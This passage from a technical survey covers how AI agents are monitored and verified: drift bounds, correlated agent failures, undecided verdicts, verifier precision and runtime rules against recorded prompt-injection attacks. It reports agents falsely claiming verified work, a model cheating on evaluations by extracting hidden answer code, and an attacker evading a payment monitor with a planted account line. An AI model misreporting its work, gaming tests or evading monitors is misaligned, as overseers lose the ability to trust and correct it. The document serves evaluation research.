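The distribution term counts actions and ignores their order. An agent that always pays before checking identity has the same mix of actions as one that checks first, so only the compliance term reflects the breach of R1. But a week of unusual customers can raise the score of an agent that keeps every rule.

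In Bhardwaj and colleagues' model, drift grows at a rate α, recovery pulls it back at a rate γ, and random noise of size σ disturbs it. The long-run average drift is α/γ. Their design criterion, γ > α, keeps expected drift below 1, which is a weak requirement because the score cannot exceed 1 anyway. They also give a more useful bound on large deviations, in which the probability that drift exceeds α/γ + η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). With α = 0.05, γ = 0.25 and σ = 0.1, drift averages 0.2 and exceeds 0.5 at most about 11% of the time, if real drift behaves like the model.

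### Agents that fail together

Many deployments use several agents in sequence, and engineers usually certify the whole system by multiplying the agents' reliabilities. If one agent drafts refunds and another sends them, and each satisfies its contract in 90% of sessions, the product is 81%. This assumes the agents fail independently.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. Code scored the results, and the analysis plan was preregistered. When both agents ran on the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no significant further improvement.

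Whether this matters depends on why there are two agents. The table assumes that each agent fails in 10% of sessions and that the 90% overlap also holds at that failure rate.

| | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 81% | 89.5% |
| Both agents fail | 1% | 9.5% |

If the task needs both agents to succeed, multiplying their success probabilities gives a conservative estimate. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, the shop expects to miss 1% of them but actually misses 9.5%. Bensalem and colleagues, who propose three successive layers of checks, expect a shared model to make their safety bounds too pessimistic. That is correct if every layer has to succeed, but when one layer serves as a backup for another, a shared model makes the bounds too optimistic.

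Without any assumption about how the agents' failures are related, the lower bound on the probability that all m agents succeed is the sum of their reliabilities minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. This bound is often useless. For four agents that are each 75% reliable, it is zero.

Fitting a statistical model of the dependence does not solve the problem. Suppose each of three stages succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Under a common model, all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but a rate of 33.0% fits the same measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model is too optimistic in this way, collecting more data makes the certificate worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a success rate that is too high.

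The certificate gives the lowest probability that all stages succeed, across every joint pattern of successes and failures that fits the measured rates, with an allowance for sampling error. On data from four stages, the rates for single stages and pairs guaranteed a probability of at least 24.6% that all four succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. The certificate holds only for the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that produced the data. The measurements of dependence all use the hard verdicts, so they provide no evidence on how quickly agents recover from soft breaches.

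### Grades of violation

While C_soft measures how many rules fail at once, robust LTL (rLTL) grades how persistently a run breaks a single rule. In rLTL, the rule "s always holds" has five possible values:

| Value | Over the whole run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | s always holds |
| 0111 | s fails at some points but holds for good from some point on |
| 0011 | s keeps failing and keeps holding again, without end |
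| 0001 | s holds at some points but eventually fails for good |
| 0000 | s never holds |

From left to right, the digits show whether s holds always, from some point on, again and again, and at least once.

Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, build monitors that give each digit of the rLTL truth value its own LTL3 verdict of 1, 0 or "?". In their example, a drone should always fly stably. Before take-off, the output is ????. If wind makes the take-off shaky, the output becomes 0???, then changes to 0??1 once the drone steadies. An LTL3 monitor would return "violated" at take-off and never show the improvement.

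Bauer and colleagues tested their LTL3 monitors on a set of formulas, 44% of which were not monitorable. Mascle and colleagues show that all of them are monitorable in rLTL, and that the monitors are no larger in the worst case than those for LTL.

For the shop's rules, the gain is smaller than these figures suggest. A monitor for a plain "always" rule can settle only the first and last digits, because the middle two depend on the endless future. If R3 is "the agent never leaks", the output is 0??1 after one leak and still 0??1 after a hundred. For R2, the output becomes ???1 as soon as the log contains any event other than a refund, and never changes again. The final 1 means that at some point, if the agent issued a refund, a confirmation followed. An event that isn't a refund makes this trivially true. Limits such as "no more than two leaks" or "recovery within three steps" are more useful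 for sessions that end.

In ContrAgent, a contract stops binding the agent once the environment permanently breaks the assumption, whereas in rLTL the agent's guarantee may weaken only as far as the assumption did. Suppose the contract says that if the payment service is always available, the agent always pays on time. If the service fails for one day and then works for good, the assumption has the value 0111, so the agent must also pay on time from some point on. If the agent instead pays late again and again, the contract has the value 0011, which is a violation.

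### Specifications that the system can no longer meet

A specification may have to be rewritten when one of its assumptions turns out to be wrong. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies this for GR(1), a restricted form of LTL with assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. A tool can generate a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, while unrestricted LTL takes doubly exponential time. The generated controller keeps its guarantees only while the assumptions hold, and it may do anything after a single breach.

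The main example is a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. It guarantees that every request eventually gets access, that no device has access while the connection is locked, and that the two devices never have access at the same time. If the connection could stay locked forever, no controller could meet the first two guarantees, so the specification assumes the connection is never locked.

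An earlier repair method handled a lock by deleting both the assumption that the connection is always active and the ban on access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the assumption to "the connection always becomes active again", which preserves every guarantee. Their method explores and ranks many possible rewrites, and in their case studies it found versions that kept all the original guarantees.

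However, the rewrite makes the assumption harder to verify. If the shop assumes that the payment service is always available, a monitor can report a breach at the first outage. If the shop weakens this to "the service always comes back", no log can refute the assumption, which is the defect R2 had.

As with R2, a deadline solves this. "The service comes back within an hour" is a stronger assumption than "it always comes back", so any guarantee achievable under the weaker assumption is also achievable under the stronger one. The shop only has to make sure the deadline is realistic. It cannot regenerate its language model from a specification, but it can rewrite the rules its verifier enforces in the same way.

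### Verdicts over repeated runs

A promise such as "95% of sessions" concerns many runs, so a verifier can support it only with statistics. Bhardwaj gives AgentAssay three verdicts for this purpose. The tester runs the agent n times on the same scenario, and each run passes or fails. If p̂ is the share of passes, AgentAssay computes the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

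[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The verdict is PASS if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, FAIL if the whole interval is below it, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of 85%. If the agent passes 46 of 50 runs, the interval is about 81% to 97%, so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. If it passes 184 of 200, the rate is again 92%, but the interval is now about 87% to 95% and the verdict is PASS. By the same formula, every possible result falls into one of three zones:

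| Runs | FAIL | INCONCLUSIVE | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–37 passes | 38–47 passes | 48–50 passes |
| 200 | 0–160 passes | 161–179 passes | 180–200 passes |

This verdict is undecided because the sample is too small, and the remedy is more runs, which can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars for complex agents on frontier models. If the true rate is very close to 85%, even thousands of runs may not be enough to decide.

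A team that adds runs after each INCONCLUSIVE and stops at the first PASS gives itself many chances to pass by luck. The interval's 95% confidence applies to a number of runs fixed in advance. AgentAssay also offers a sequential test, which returns PASS, FAIL or "continue" after every run and controls the overall error rates. In Bhardwaj's evaluation, it cut the number of runs by 78%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* has another test for teams that watch a dashboard and may stop at any moment.

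AgentAssay also compares a new version of an agent with an old one. The new version fails if the drop in its pass rate is statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum. It passes only if the test finds no significant drop and had enough runs to detect one. If the test finds no significant drop but had too few runs, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE, so a team cannot get a PASS by testing too little. For a suite of scenarios, AgentAssay combines the verdicts in the same way as Kleene's strong "and".

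### What undecided checks do to a violation rate

AgentAssay's third verdict applies to a set of runs, but each run must still count as a pass or a failure. Real checks often end undecided, which affects any rate calculated from them.

Suppose a verifier makes n checks, of which V end violated and U undecided, and its decided verdicts are sound. The agent broke the rule in all V violated cases and in none of the satisfied ones. Among the undecided cases, it may have broken the rule in none, in all U, or in any number in between. The true violation rate therefore satisfies:

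V/n ≤ violation rate ≤ (V + U)/n

Nobody can narrow this range without further information, because both ends fit the evidence. Its width is U/n, the share of undecided checks. In the first section's example, 10 of the 100 checks were violated and 30 were undecided, so the range is 10% to 40%. The true rate was 13%.

The range can be very wide. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and introduced obstacles such as a read-only folder. When an agent finished, it stated on a form whether it had verified its work. The researchers then audited the claims of successful verification. They counted a claim as supported only if the log showed a successful, task-related execution of the exact version the agent delivered, so a test run before the agent's last edit was not enough. They counted a claim as contradicted if a review confirmed that the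 record conflicted with it, and as unresolved otherwise.

Of 5,674 positive claims, 37 were supported, 17 contradicted and 5,620 unresolved. The share of false claims is therefore between 0.3% (17/5,674) and 99.3% (5,637/5,674). Quoting only the lower bound would be accurate, but it would suggest that agents almost never make false claims. Leaving out the unresolved claims gives 17 of 54, or 31%, but this assumes that the unresolved claims resemble the decided ones, for which there is no evidence. The records cannot establish how often the agents made false claims, so the audit shows very little about their honesty.

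Counting only proven cases gives the lower end of the range. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. It found nine such reports, all of which claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid false accusations, but it means that nine is a minimum for the number of unfounded reports.

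Human review, like a stricter log, can reduce the unresolved share. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), two of the researchers independently read each claim alongside the original request and the work records. They classified 339 claims and left 56, about 14%, unresolved. They also separated claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence, since a lack of support does not prove a claim false. The study sorts claims by what is wrong with them, so its counts do not give a rate of false reports.

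The shop can narrow the range by examining a random sample of the undecided cases. Suppose the agent sent 1,000 files to couriers. The verifier found customer data in 10, cleared 690 and could not read 300, so the leak rate is between 1% and 31%. Staff then read a random 100 of the 300 unread files and find customer data in two. The Wilson interval for the unread files is about 0.6% to 7%, which puts the overall leak rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The sample reduces the range from 30 percentage points to about two, but leaves a 5% risk that the interval is wrong.

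This works only if later evidence can settle the question. Chen and colleagues point out that a successful test after the run cannot establish what the agent verified during the run. Testing all 5,620 unresolved programs could show which ones work without showing which claims were true.

Sometimes the upper end cannot fall. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers agents whose own operators write the records. To support a claim such as "the agent never acted without authorisation", an auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded action, for example a complete action log kept by someone else. Without such evidence, a sound rule can never return SUPPORTED, though it can still return CONTRADICTED, for example if the agent's own log shows an action and a complete, independent list of permissions contains none that covers it. Every check then ends violated or undecided, so V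 + U = n and the upper end stays at 100% however many checks the auditor makes.

The same reasoning applies to AgentAssay's runs. A careful tester returns PASS only if the agent would pass with every undecided run counted as a failure, and FAIL only if it would fail with every undecided run counted as a pass. Suppose the required pass rate is 85% and 200 runs give 184 passes, 4 failures and 12 undecided. The verdict is PASS, since 184 passes are enough even if all the undecided runs count as failures. With 175 passes, 5 failures and 20 undecided, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE, and the tester could settle it with better logs, without any new runs.

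### A clause that limits undecided checks

The bounds determine how strict a limit on verification must be. If the shop wants to claim that no more than 1.5% of courier files contained customer data, violated and undecided checks on R3 must together stay below 1.5%. The following clause, including its figures, is an invented example for the refund agent.

1. Each month, the verifier counts one check per rule for every closed session to which the rule applies. A session drops out as "not applicable" only if a record shows why.
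2. The share of undecided checks may not exceed these limits:

| Rule | Evidence missing or stale | Verifier failed | Waiting for a reader | All reasons together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (identity check) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| R2 (confirmation) | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| R3 (customer data) | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| R4 (adequate reason) | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

3. For R3, violated and undecided checks together may not exceed 1.5%.
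4. If ten checks in a row on the same rule end undecided, the agent stops the actions that the rule covers until the verifier works again.
5. If the agent had to write a record and did not, this is a breach of its duty to keep records. The rule that the record would have settled stays undecided.

The limits differ by rule. Checking R1 takes two log entries, so almost every check should reach a verdict, whereas R4 depends on how many cases the readers can handle. The reasons have separate columns to show who has to act. A rise in the first column points to a problem with the logs, and a rise in the second points to a problem with the verifier.

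The first item is necessary because sessions marked "not applicable" don't count towards the limits, so a developer could otherwise meet every limit by giving difficult cases that label. The fourth item is necessary because a monthly share doesn't show when the undecided checks happened. In a month with 10,000 sessions, a 1% limit allows 100 undecided checks, and all of them could fall in the hour when an attacker has switched off the log. This item plays the same role for verification as k does for behaviour. The fifth item depends on a list of required records that exists before the run, like the list of protected files in Bounded Loops. If the recorder loses events, it should at least mark how many, so that a verifier can still decide some of the affected rules.

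The published frameworks supply parts of such a clause but no agreed wording. The contract in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* has places for preconditions, hard and soft rules, limits on authority and recovery steps, but not for undecided checks. AgentAssay has a required pass rate and a third verdict, but its single runs can only pass or fail. Zabolotnii's contracts block an action when a gate is unknown, but this rule applies to each action separately, not to a month of actions taken together. The schemes also use different names for the reasons. For now, the shop and its supplier would have to negotiate the categories, percentages and consequences themselves.

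### Contracts when conditions change

All these limits rest on past data, which a new kind of customer, a new payment service or an update to the language model can make misleading. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two forms of this deployment drift. In environmental drift, the agent's surroundings move away from the conditions under which it was certified. In generative drift, the language model produces kinds of plans that it did not produce before.

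An ordinary contract's guarantee becomes void as soon as an assumption fails, however slightly. Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts instead. If the environment violates an assumption by at most ε, the agent may miss its guarantee by at most an amount proportional to ε. For example, if a shop certified its agent for 100 requests an hour and the agent receives 110, confirmations might take a few minutes longer, but the delay would still be bounded.

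A degradation bound requires a way to measure distance. Such measures exist for times and quantities, and some temporal logics already use them, but nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of texts and plans. "Refund 40 euros" and "refund 400 euros" differ by one character but require very different actions, while two customers can make the same request without sharing a word. Existing methods for certifying a model against small input changes count the changed tokens, so they miss the difference in meaning between the two refunds.

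Bensalem and colleagues present graceful degradation as an open problem. They regard soft violations in behavioural contracts as a useful early sign of drift, but there is still no theorem that derives the loss of guarantee from the amount of drift. There are also no methods for working out from observed breaches how far to relax an assumption, or for updating a certificate step by step instead of starting again. If the agent ends up in a situation that its certification excluded altogether, there is no guarantee to degrade, and the agent should stop or hand over to a person.

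The shop could use the drift score to detect that something has changed, but not to determine how far the old guarantees still hold. After a change of model, the shop has to collect new evidence. With a required pass rate of 85%, AgentAssay's rule needs at least 22 new runs, all of them successful, before it can return PASS again.

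## Measuring precision and coverage

Before the shop agrees to any limit on undecided checks, it needs to know how often the decided verdicts are right. Four measures help with this, provided someone has established the truth about a sample of checks:

- Precision is the share of "violated" verdicts that are correct.
- Recall is the share of actual violations that the verifier reports as violated. A violation that it leaves undecided counts as unreported.
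- Coverage is the share of checks that end in a decided verdict.
- The error among decided verdicts is the share of them that are wrong, in either direction.

Suppose auditors have examined 1,000 checks and found 50 violations. Verifier A decides every check. It catches 40 violations, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Verifier B leaves 300 checks undecided, 15 of them violations. Among the other 700, it catches 30 violations, misses 5 and raises 7 false alarms.

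| Measure | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40/135 = 29.6% | 30/37 = 81.1% |
| Recall | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Coverage | 1,000/1,000 = 100% | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| Error among decided verdicts | 105/1,000 = 10.5% | 12/700 = 1.7% |

About 70% of A's alarms are false, compared with about 20% of B's. B's supplier could advertise a recall of 86% (30 of 35) by leaving out the undecided violations, so a recall figure needs a note on whether it includes them.

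The shop still has to handle the actions that B's 300 undecided checks covered. The next table shows the results of allowing them all or blocking them all.

| Policy | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Wrongful blocks | Precision of the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 95 | 29.6% |
| B, undecided allowed | 30 | 20 | 7 | 81.1% |
| B, undecided blocked | 45 | 5 | 292 | 13.4% |

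Blocking the undecided actions gives B the highest recall of the three but the lowest precision, because 285 of those actions were harmless. Allowing them preserves B's precision, but the shop then misses twice as many violations as it would with A.

*SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) reports its main results under the second policy, counting undecided turns as acceptable. Its system checks customer-service dialogues turn by turn, using rules and small language models. A turn is undecided if no check finds a fault but at least one abstains. On one test, in which 126 of 250 turns contained a planted fault, the system reached an F1 score of 0.866, against 0.797 for the best GPT-4.1 judge. In that score, a faulty turn left undecided counts as a miss, while an undecided faultless turn does not lower the score. The system decides 81% to 91% of individual checks, but coverage is probably lower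 for whole turns, because one abstention can leave a turn undecided.

Leaving out undecided cases can improve a score without the verifier catching anything more. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations, includes a rule-based tool that cannot verify 12% to 14% of the entries. Without those entries, the tool's recall rises from 0.820 to 0.992 and its false alarm rate hardly changes. For the better-calibrated language models, setting aside their least certain tenth of entries reduces false alarms. Coverage also depends on the prompt. Rewording it raised the share of entries that Claude Sonnet called uncertain from 2.0% to 8.7%.

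*Trust but Verify* (2026) therefore treats precision at a given coverage as the relevant result. To compare A with B this way, the shop would set aside A's 300 least certain answers too, which it can do only if A reports a usable confidence.

### What a missing verdict should cost

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing verdict as wrong. The paper studies harnesses, the programs through which a language model reads files and runs commands. Each harness must write a verifier for a task before any agent has attempted it. The verifier later judges a set of attempts, or candidates, and returns PASS, FAIL or no verdict for each. The paper's score, κ\*, is Cohen's κ computed after replacing each missing verdict with the opposite of the correct one.

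The clearest results come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The test covered 189 candidates for 33 tasks, and every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2. The pi harness had the best agreement on the candidates it judged, with a κ of 0.671, but it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189, so its κ\* was 0.048. Even perfect verdicts on the other 122 would have given a κ\* of only about 0.27 if the missing verdicts were spread evenly across correct and faulty candidates.

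Veritas, the researchers' own harness, left only 7 candidates without a verdict. Its κ\* of 0.465 beat all seven existing harnesses, although Claude Code reached 0.586 once the researchers added Veritas's instructions and rule library to it. Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the 33 reference solutions, which the benchmark supplies as correct answers. They rejected at least 11 of them, even if all seven missing verdicts were for reference solutions. The verifiers did much better when an agent had done nothing, rejecting the result on 97% of the tasks.

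Reporting κ\* together with the agreement on judged cases helps to locate a fault. Veritas normally tells the harness what evidence the finished verifier will see. When Zhang and colleagues removed this information on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, κ\* fell from 0.741 to 0.579. Agreement on judged candidates fell only from 0.807 to 0.779, while the number without a verdict rose from 15 to 46. Most of the loss therefore came from missing verdicts. (Small differences in κ\* need caution. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead over it there.)

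Under κ\*, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, whereas SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify software before it runs, scores a wrong answer below "unknown". Under the rules in *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024), "unknown" scores 0. A confirmed report of a violation scores 1 point, and a false alarm loses 16. A confirmed report that the program is correct scores 2 points, and a wrong one loses 32. For either answer, a tool gains on average only if its probability of being right is more than 16/17, or about 94%.

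The scores differ on which of the two verifiers in the example is better. The table also includes a measure from *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) that averages the recall for violations and the recall for non-violations, counting unusable outputs as wrong.

| Score | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| κ on decided checks | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| κ\* | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Balanced accuracy, undecided counted as wrong | 85% | 65% |
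| Points under the SV-COMP rules | −90 | 1,074 |

Giving the full penalty when there is no verdict makes sense for Zhang and colleagues' purpose. They want verifiers for systems that improve themselves by selecting among attempts, and such a system cannot learn from a task whose verifier crashes or is missing. The same penalty would be wrong for a verifier that correctly reports missing evidence, because it would reward guessing. But if abstaining carries no penalty, a verifier can raise its precision by answering only the easy cases. SV-COMP limits this by giving points only for answers.

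The cost of an abstention depends on what the shop does with the undecided case. Under the shop's cost rule (1,000 euros for a missed violation, 20 for a wrongful block, 5 for a review), A's errors cost 11,900 euros and B's cost 5,140. B is therefore cheaper overall if each of its 300 undecided checks costs less than about 22.50 euros. Reviewing an undecided case costs 5 euros if the review makes no errors, while blocking costs 19 on average and allowing costs 50. B is thus cheaper than A if the shop reviews or blocks the undecided cases, but more expensive if the shop allows them.

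It also helps to report the two kinds of answer separately. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes two overall rankings in the latest competition, one counting only points for reported violations and the other only points for reported correctness.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured them on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which individually harmless tool calls add up to a harmful result. They wrote five rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and to clock time. Each rule requires an earlier approval before one type of risky action:

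1. deleting or cancelling something;
2. switching off a protection;
3. moving money;
4. sending data out;
5. operating or configuring a device.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs (GPT-4o) | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so it can't be calculated from the table alone. If 5% of 1,000 runs were attacks, these AgentDojo rates would give about 35 correct alarms and 278 false ones, a precision of 11%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking.

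The monitoring software is probably not the source of the false alarms, since four monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 runs on STAC. The main problem is that the logs contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve an action that the agent proposes later. The rules then flag every risky action, including those the user asked for. Many of these alarms are correct under a literal reading of the rules, because the agent did move money without a separate approval, but they are false as alarms about attacks. A measurement of precision therefore has to specify whether "correct" means that the agent broke the rule or that the run was an attack.

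On τ-bench, where users reply during the run, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes a record. The same rules could distinguish approved from unapproved actions there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

More specific rules raised fewer false alarms. In the banking tests, the rule on moving money flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A version that flagged only payments to recipients absent from earlier account data reduced these figures to 70.0% and 24.0%. The percentages for harmless runs are based on only 25 runs, but across all the models with recorded runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. However, an attacker could remove the alarm in 94% of the flagged attacks by planting one line that looked like an account entry. Treating recipients as known only if they appeared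 in the reply to a lookup the agent had made stopped this particular trick and left detection unchanged.

All these rates also depend on action typing, the step that assigns each tool to a type of risky action based on keywords in the tool's name. On 54 tools that the researchers had labelled by hand, this step had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84, and it assigned 87.0% of the tools to the correct main type.

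An early version treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and so as an approval. Because "Slack" contains those letters, adding a user to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed later alarms. Correcting this and a similar confusion about read-only tools raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Replacing the types assigned by keyword with the hand labels raised detection further, to 79.9%, but also raised false alarms to 43.9%. With no approvals in the log, recognising more risky actions means flagging more harmless runs.

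On R-Judge, the five rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to cases where the harm lies in the content of a message. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records on the same benchmark, so the low rate is probably due more to these five rules than to runtime verification in general.

### Ranking what remains unresolved

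A verifier that only has to pick the best of several runs can avoid putting a price on abstention. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that ranks undecided runs below verified ones and above refuted ones. One language model breaks the agent's account into claims. Another writes the conditions that the result must meet. It sees the task and basic data about the starting state, but nothing that the agent wrote, so the agent cannot narrow its own goal. Further models propose, run and review the checks. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, from best to worst:

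| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| VERIFIED | Every check holds, on conclusive evidence |
| SUPPORTED | Every check holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| PARTIAL | Some checks are impossible in the saved environment, and the others hold |
| UNVERIFIED | A check did not complete, or all the evidence comes from the log and none from the final state |
| REFUTED | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a required condition |

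PARTIAL and UNVERIFIED are typed undecided verdicts. PARTIAL mostly corresponds to missing evidence, and UNVERIFIED to a failed verifier. An unavailable or failed check never counts as a pass, and it stays on the certificate that the system issues for each run.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded Terminal-Bench runs, five for each of 89 tasks. The choice between runs mattered on only 36 tasks, because on the others all five had passed or all five had failed. The system chose correctly on 30 of the 36, and on 80 of the 89 overall. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which gives numerical scores, was correct on 24 and 74 with the same model. Its developers report a result equivalent to about 28 and 78 with a different model, so Sun and colleagues' system leads the strongest version by only about two tasks. A task also counts as correct if a passing run ties for first place, which favours a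 system that produces more ties.

These are counts of good choices, so they give neither the precision nor the coverage of the verdicts. In two of the six mistakes, the verifier accepted a failing run because it relied on data the agent had produced. In another two, it refuted the only passing run because it read a condition too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, so every run was UNVERIFIED and the runs were ranked by the share of claims it had verified. Four of the six mistakes therefore came from decided verdicts that were wrong.

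A stronger model corrected some of these errors. In one task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document in a list, but it ranked the documents wrongly. The original model accepted the ranking and returned VERIFIED. The stronger model confirmed only what the log and the file contained, and the verdict became PARTIAL. This abstention lowered coverage but removed a false pass.

In another case, the verifier refuted a program that the benchmark had given full marks. The program had to quickly find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and a matching eigenvector. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer violated the condition in the task description. Scored against the benchmark's labels, this well-founded refutation would count as a false alarm. However, the checking takes tens of minutes per run, whereas LLM-as-a-Verifier takes seconds per comparison.

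### Three figures for one model

Evaluators sometimes know exactly what happened in a run and still have to decide how to count it. METR, which tests frontier AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

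| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

If a model solves two of ten long tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on six, its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them assumes that they resemble the rest, as does leaving unresolved claims out of an audit. In METR's case, discarding also left several of the most informative long tasks without any data, which explains the very wide interval.

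The treatment can also change a model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Better logs would not settle which figure to use, because the choice depends on what the figure is meant to measure. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as set, while counting it as success measures how often the scoring program accepts the model's result. The second figure overstates the model's skill if the cheat was easier than the task. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes that Sol's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, and it bases this view on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had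 supplied.

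## Whether a verdict can be trusted

METR could read the runs it had to score, but someone who receives a finished verdict usually can't read the run behind it and has to take several things on trust. For example, if the shop sends its bank the verdicts on R1 to R4, the bank relies on what the table lists.

| The bank relies on | What a typed verdict exposes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
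| The rule says what the shop meant | That code cannot check the rule, or that it does not apply | A formula that misstates the rule but gives a clear answer |
| The evidence is genuine and independent of the agent | Missing, stale or inadmissible evidence | A false record with the right form, source and date |
| The verifier ran as described | A crash, a time-out or a wrong version | A check that ran without errors but tested something else |
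| The reason given is the true one | Nothing by itself, though a list of the evidence used allows a comparison | A wrong code, such as "evidence missing" when the verifier never searched |

A reason code helps with failures that the verifier can detect. If the verifier makes a mistake it cannot detect, an incorrect "satisfied" verdict looks the same as a correct one.

### Altered evidence files

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) reports a computer-network experiment that tested whether verifiers detect faulty evidence. The system, EvidenceNet, decides whether a group of agents, each controlling one router, has finished changing a network's settings. A contract lists the readings needed after the change, and trusted software collects them, recording the router, the command, the time and a digital fingerprint of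 the output. Code then checks that each reading comes from the right router, is newer than the last change and shows the intended result. A language model also reads the evidence and can object, but it cannot overrule a failed check.

The code was needed to catch readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different request or predated a fault. In 27 test files with such readings, a verifier that judged only their content accepted all 27, but the code rejected them all. Adding the language model changed none of these decisions.

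The researchers then tested the language model on defects that the code had no rule for. They made four altered versions of each of six clean evidence files. Each altered version had one visible defect, such as an outdated reading or a reading that a later one contradicted.

| Verifier | Clean files accepted | Altered files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
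| Narrow rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

Each model assessed every file three times and gave the same answer each time. Checking the verdicts by asking the same model again, or by asking a second model, would have shown perfect agreement on 24 wrong verdicts.

The comparison favours the rule-based checker, because the researchers wrote it for these four defects before the test. They point out that it recognises only those four and is not a general solution for interpreting network evidence. The result is a good reason to write a rule for any defect someone can define exactly, but it doesn't show that code would catch a defect nobody had anticipated. The files also came from only six tasks, and larger models may do better. Sauron, with a different model and method, caught nearly all the faults planted in its test.

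Investigators may have to rely on such judges anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI models to read them, and still had to ask whether the models' reports were true.

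### Agents that check their own work

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-examined ten claims by an agent that it had repaired part of a program. The agent coordinates AITRAP, an online platform where AI agents solve problems, and it had announced each repair as verified. Lei and Lei looked for the promised code in the file that the agent had named. They confirmed six of the repairs. The other four turned out as follows:

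- In two cases, the code was in a different file.
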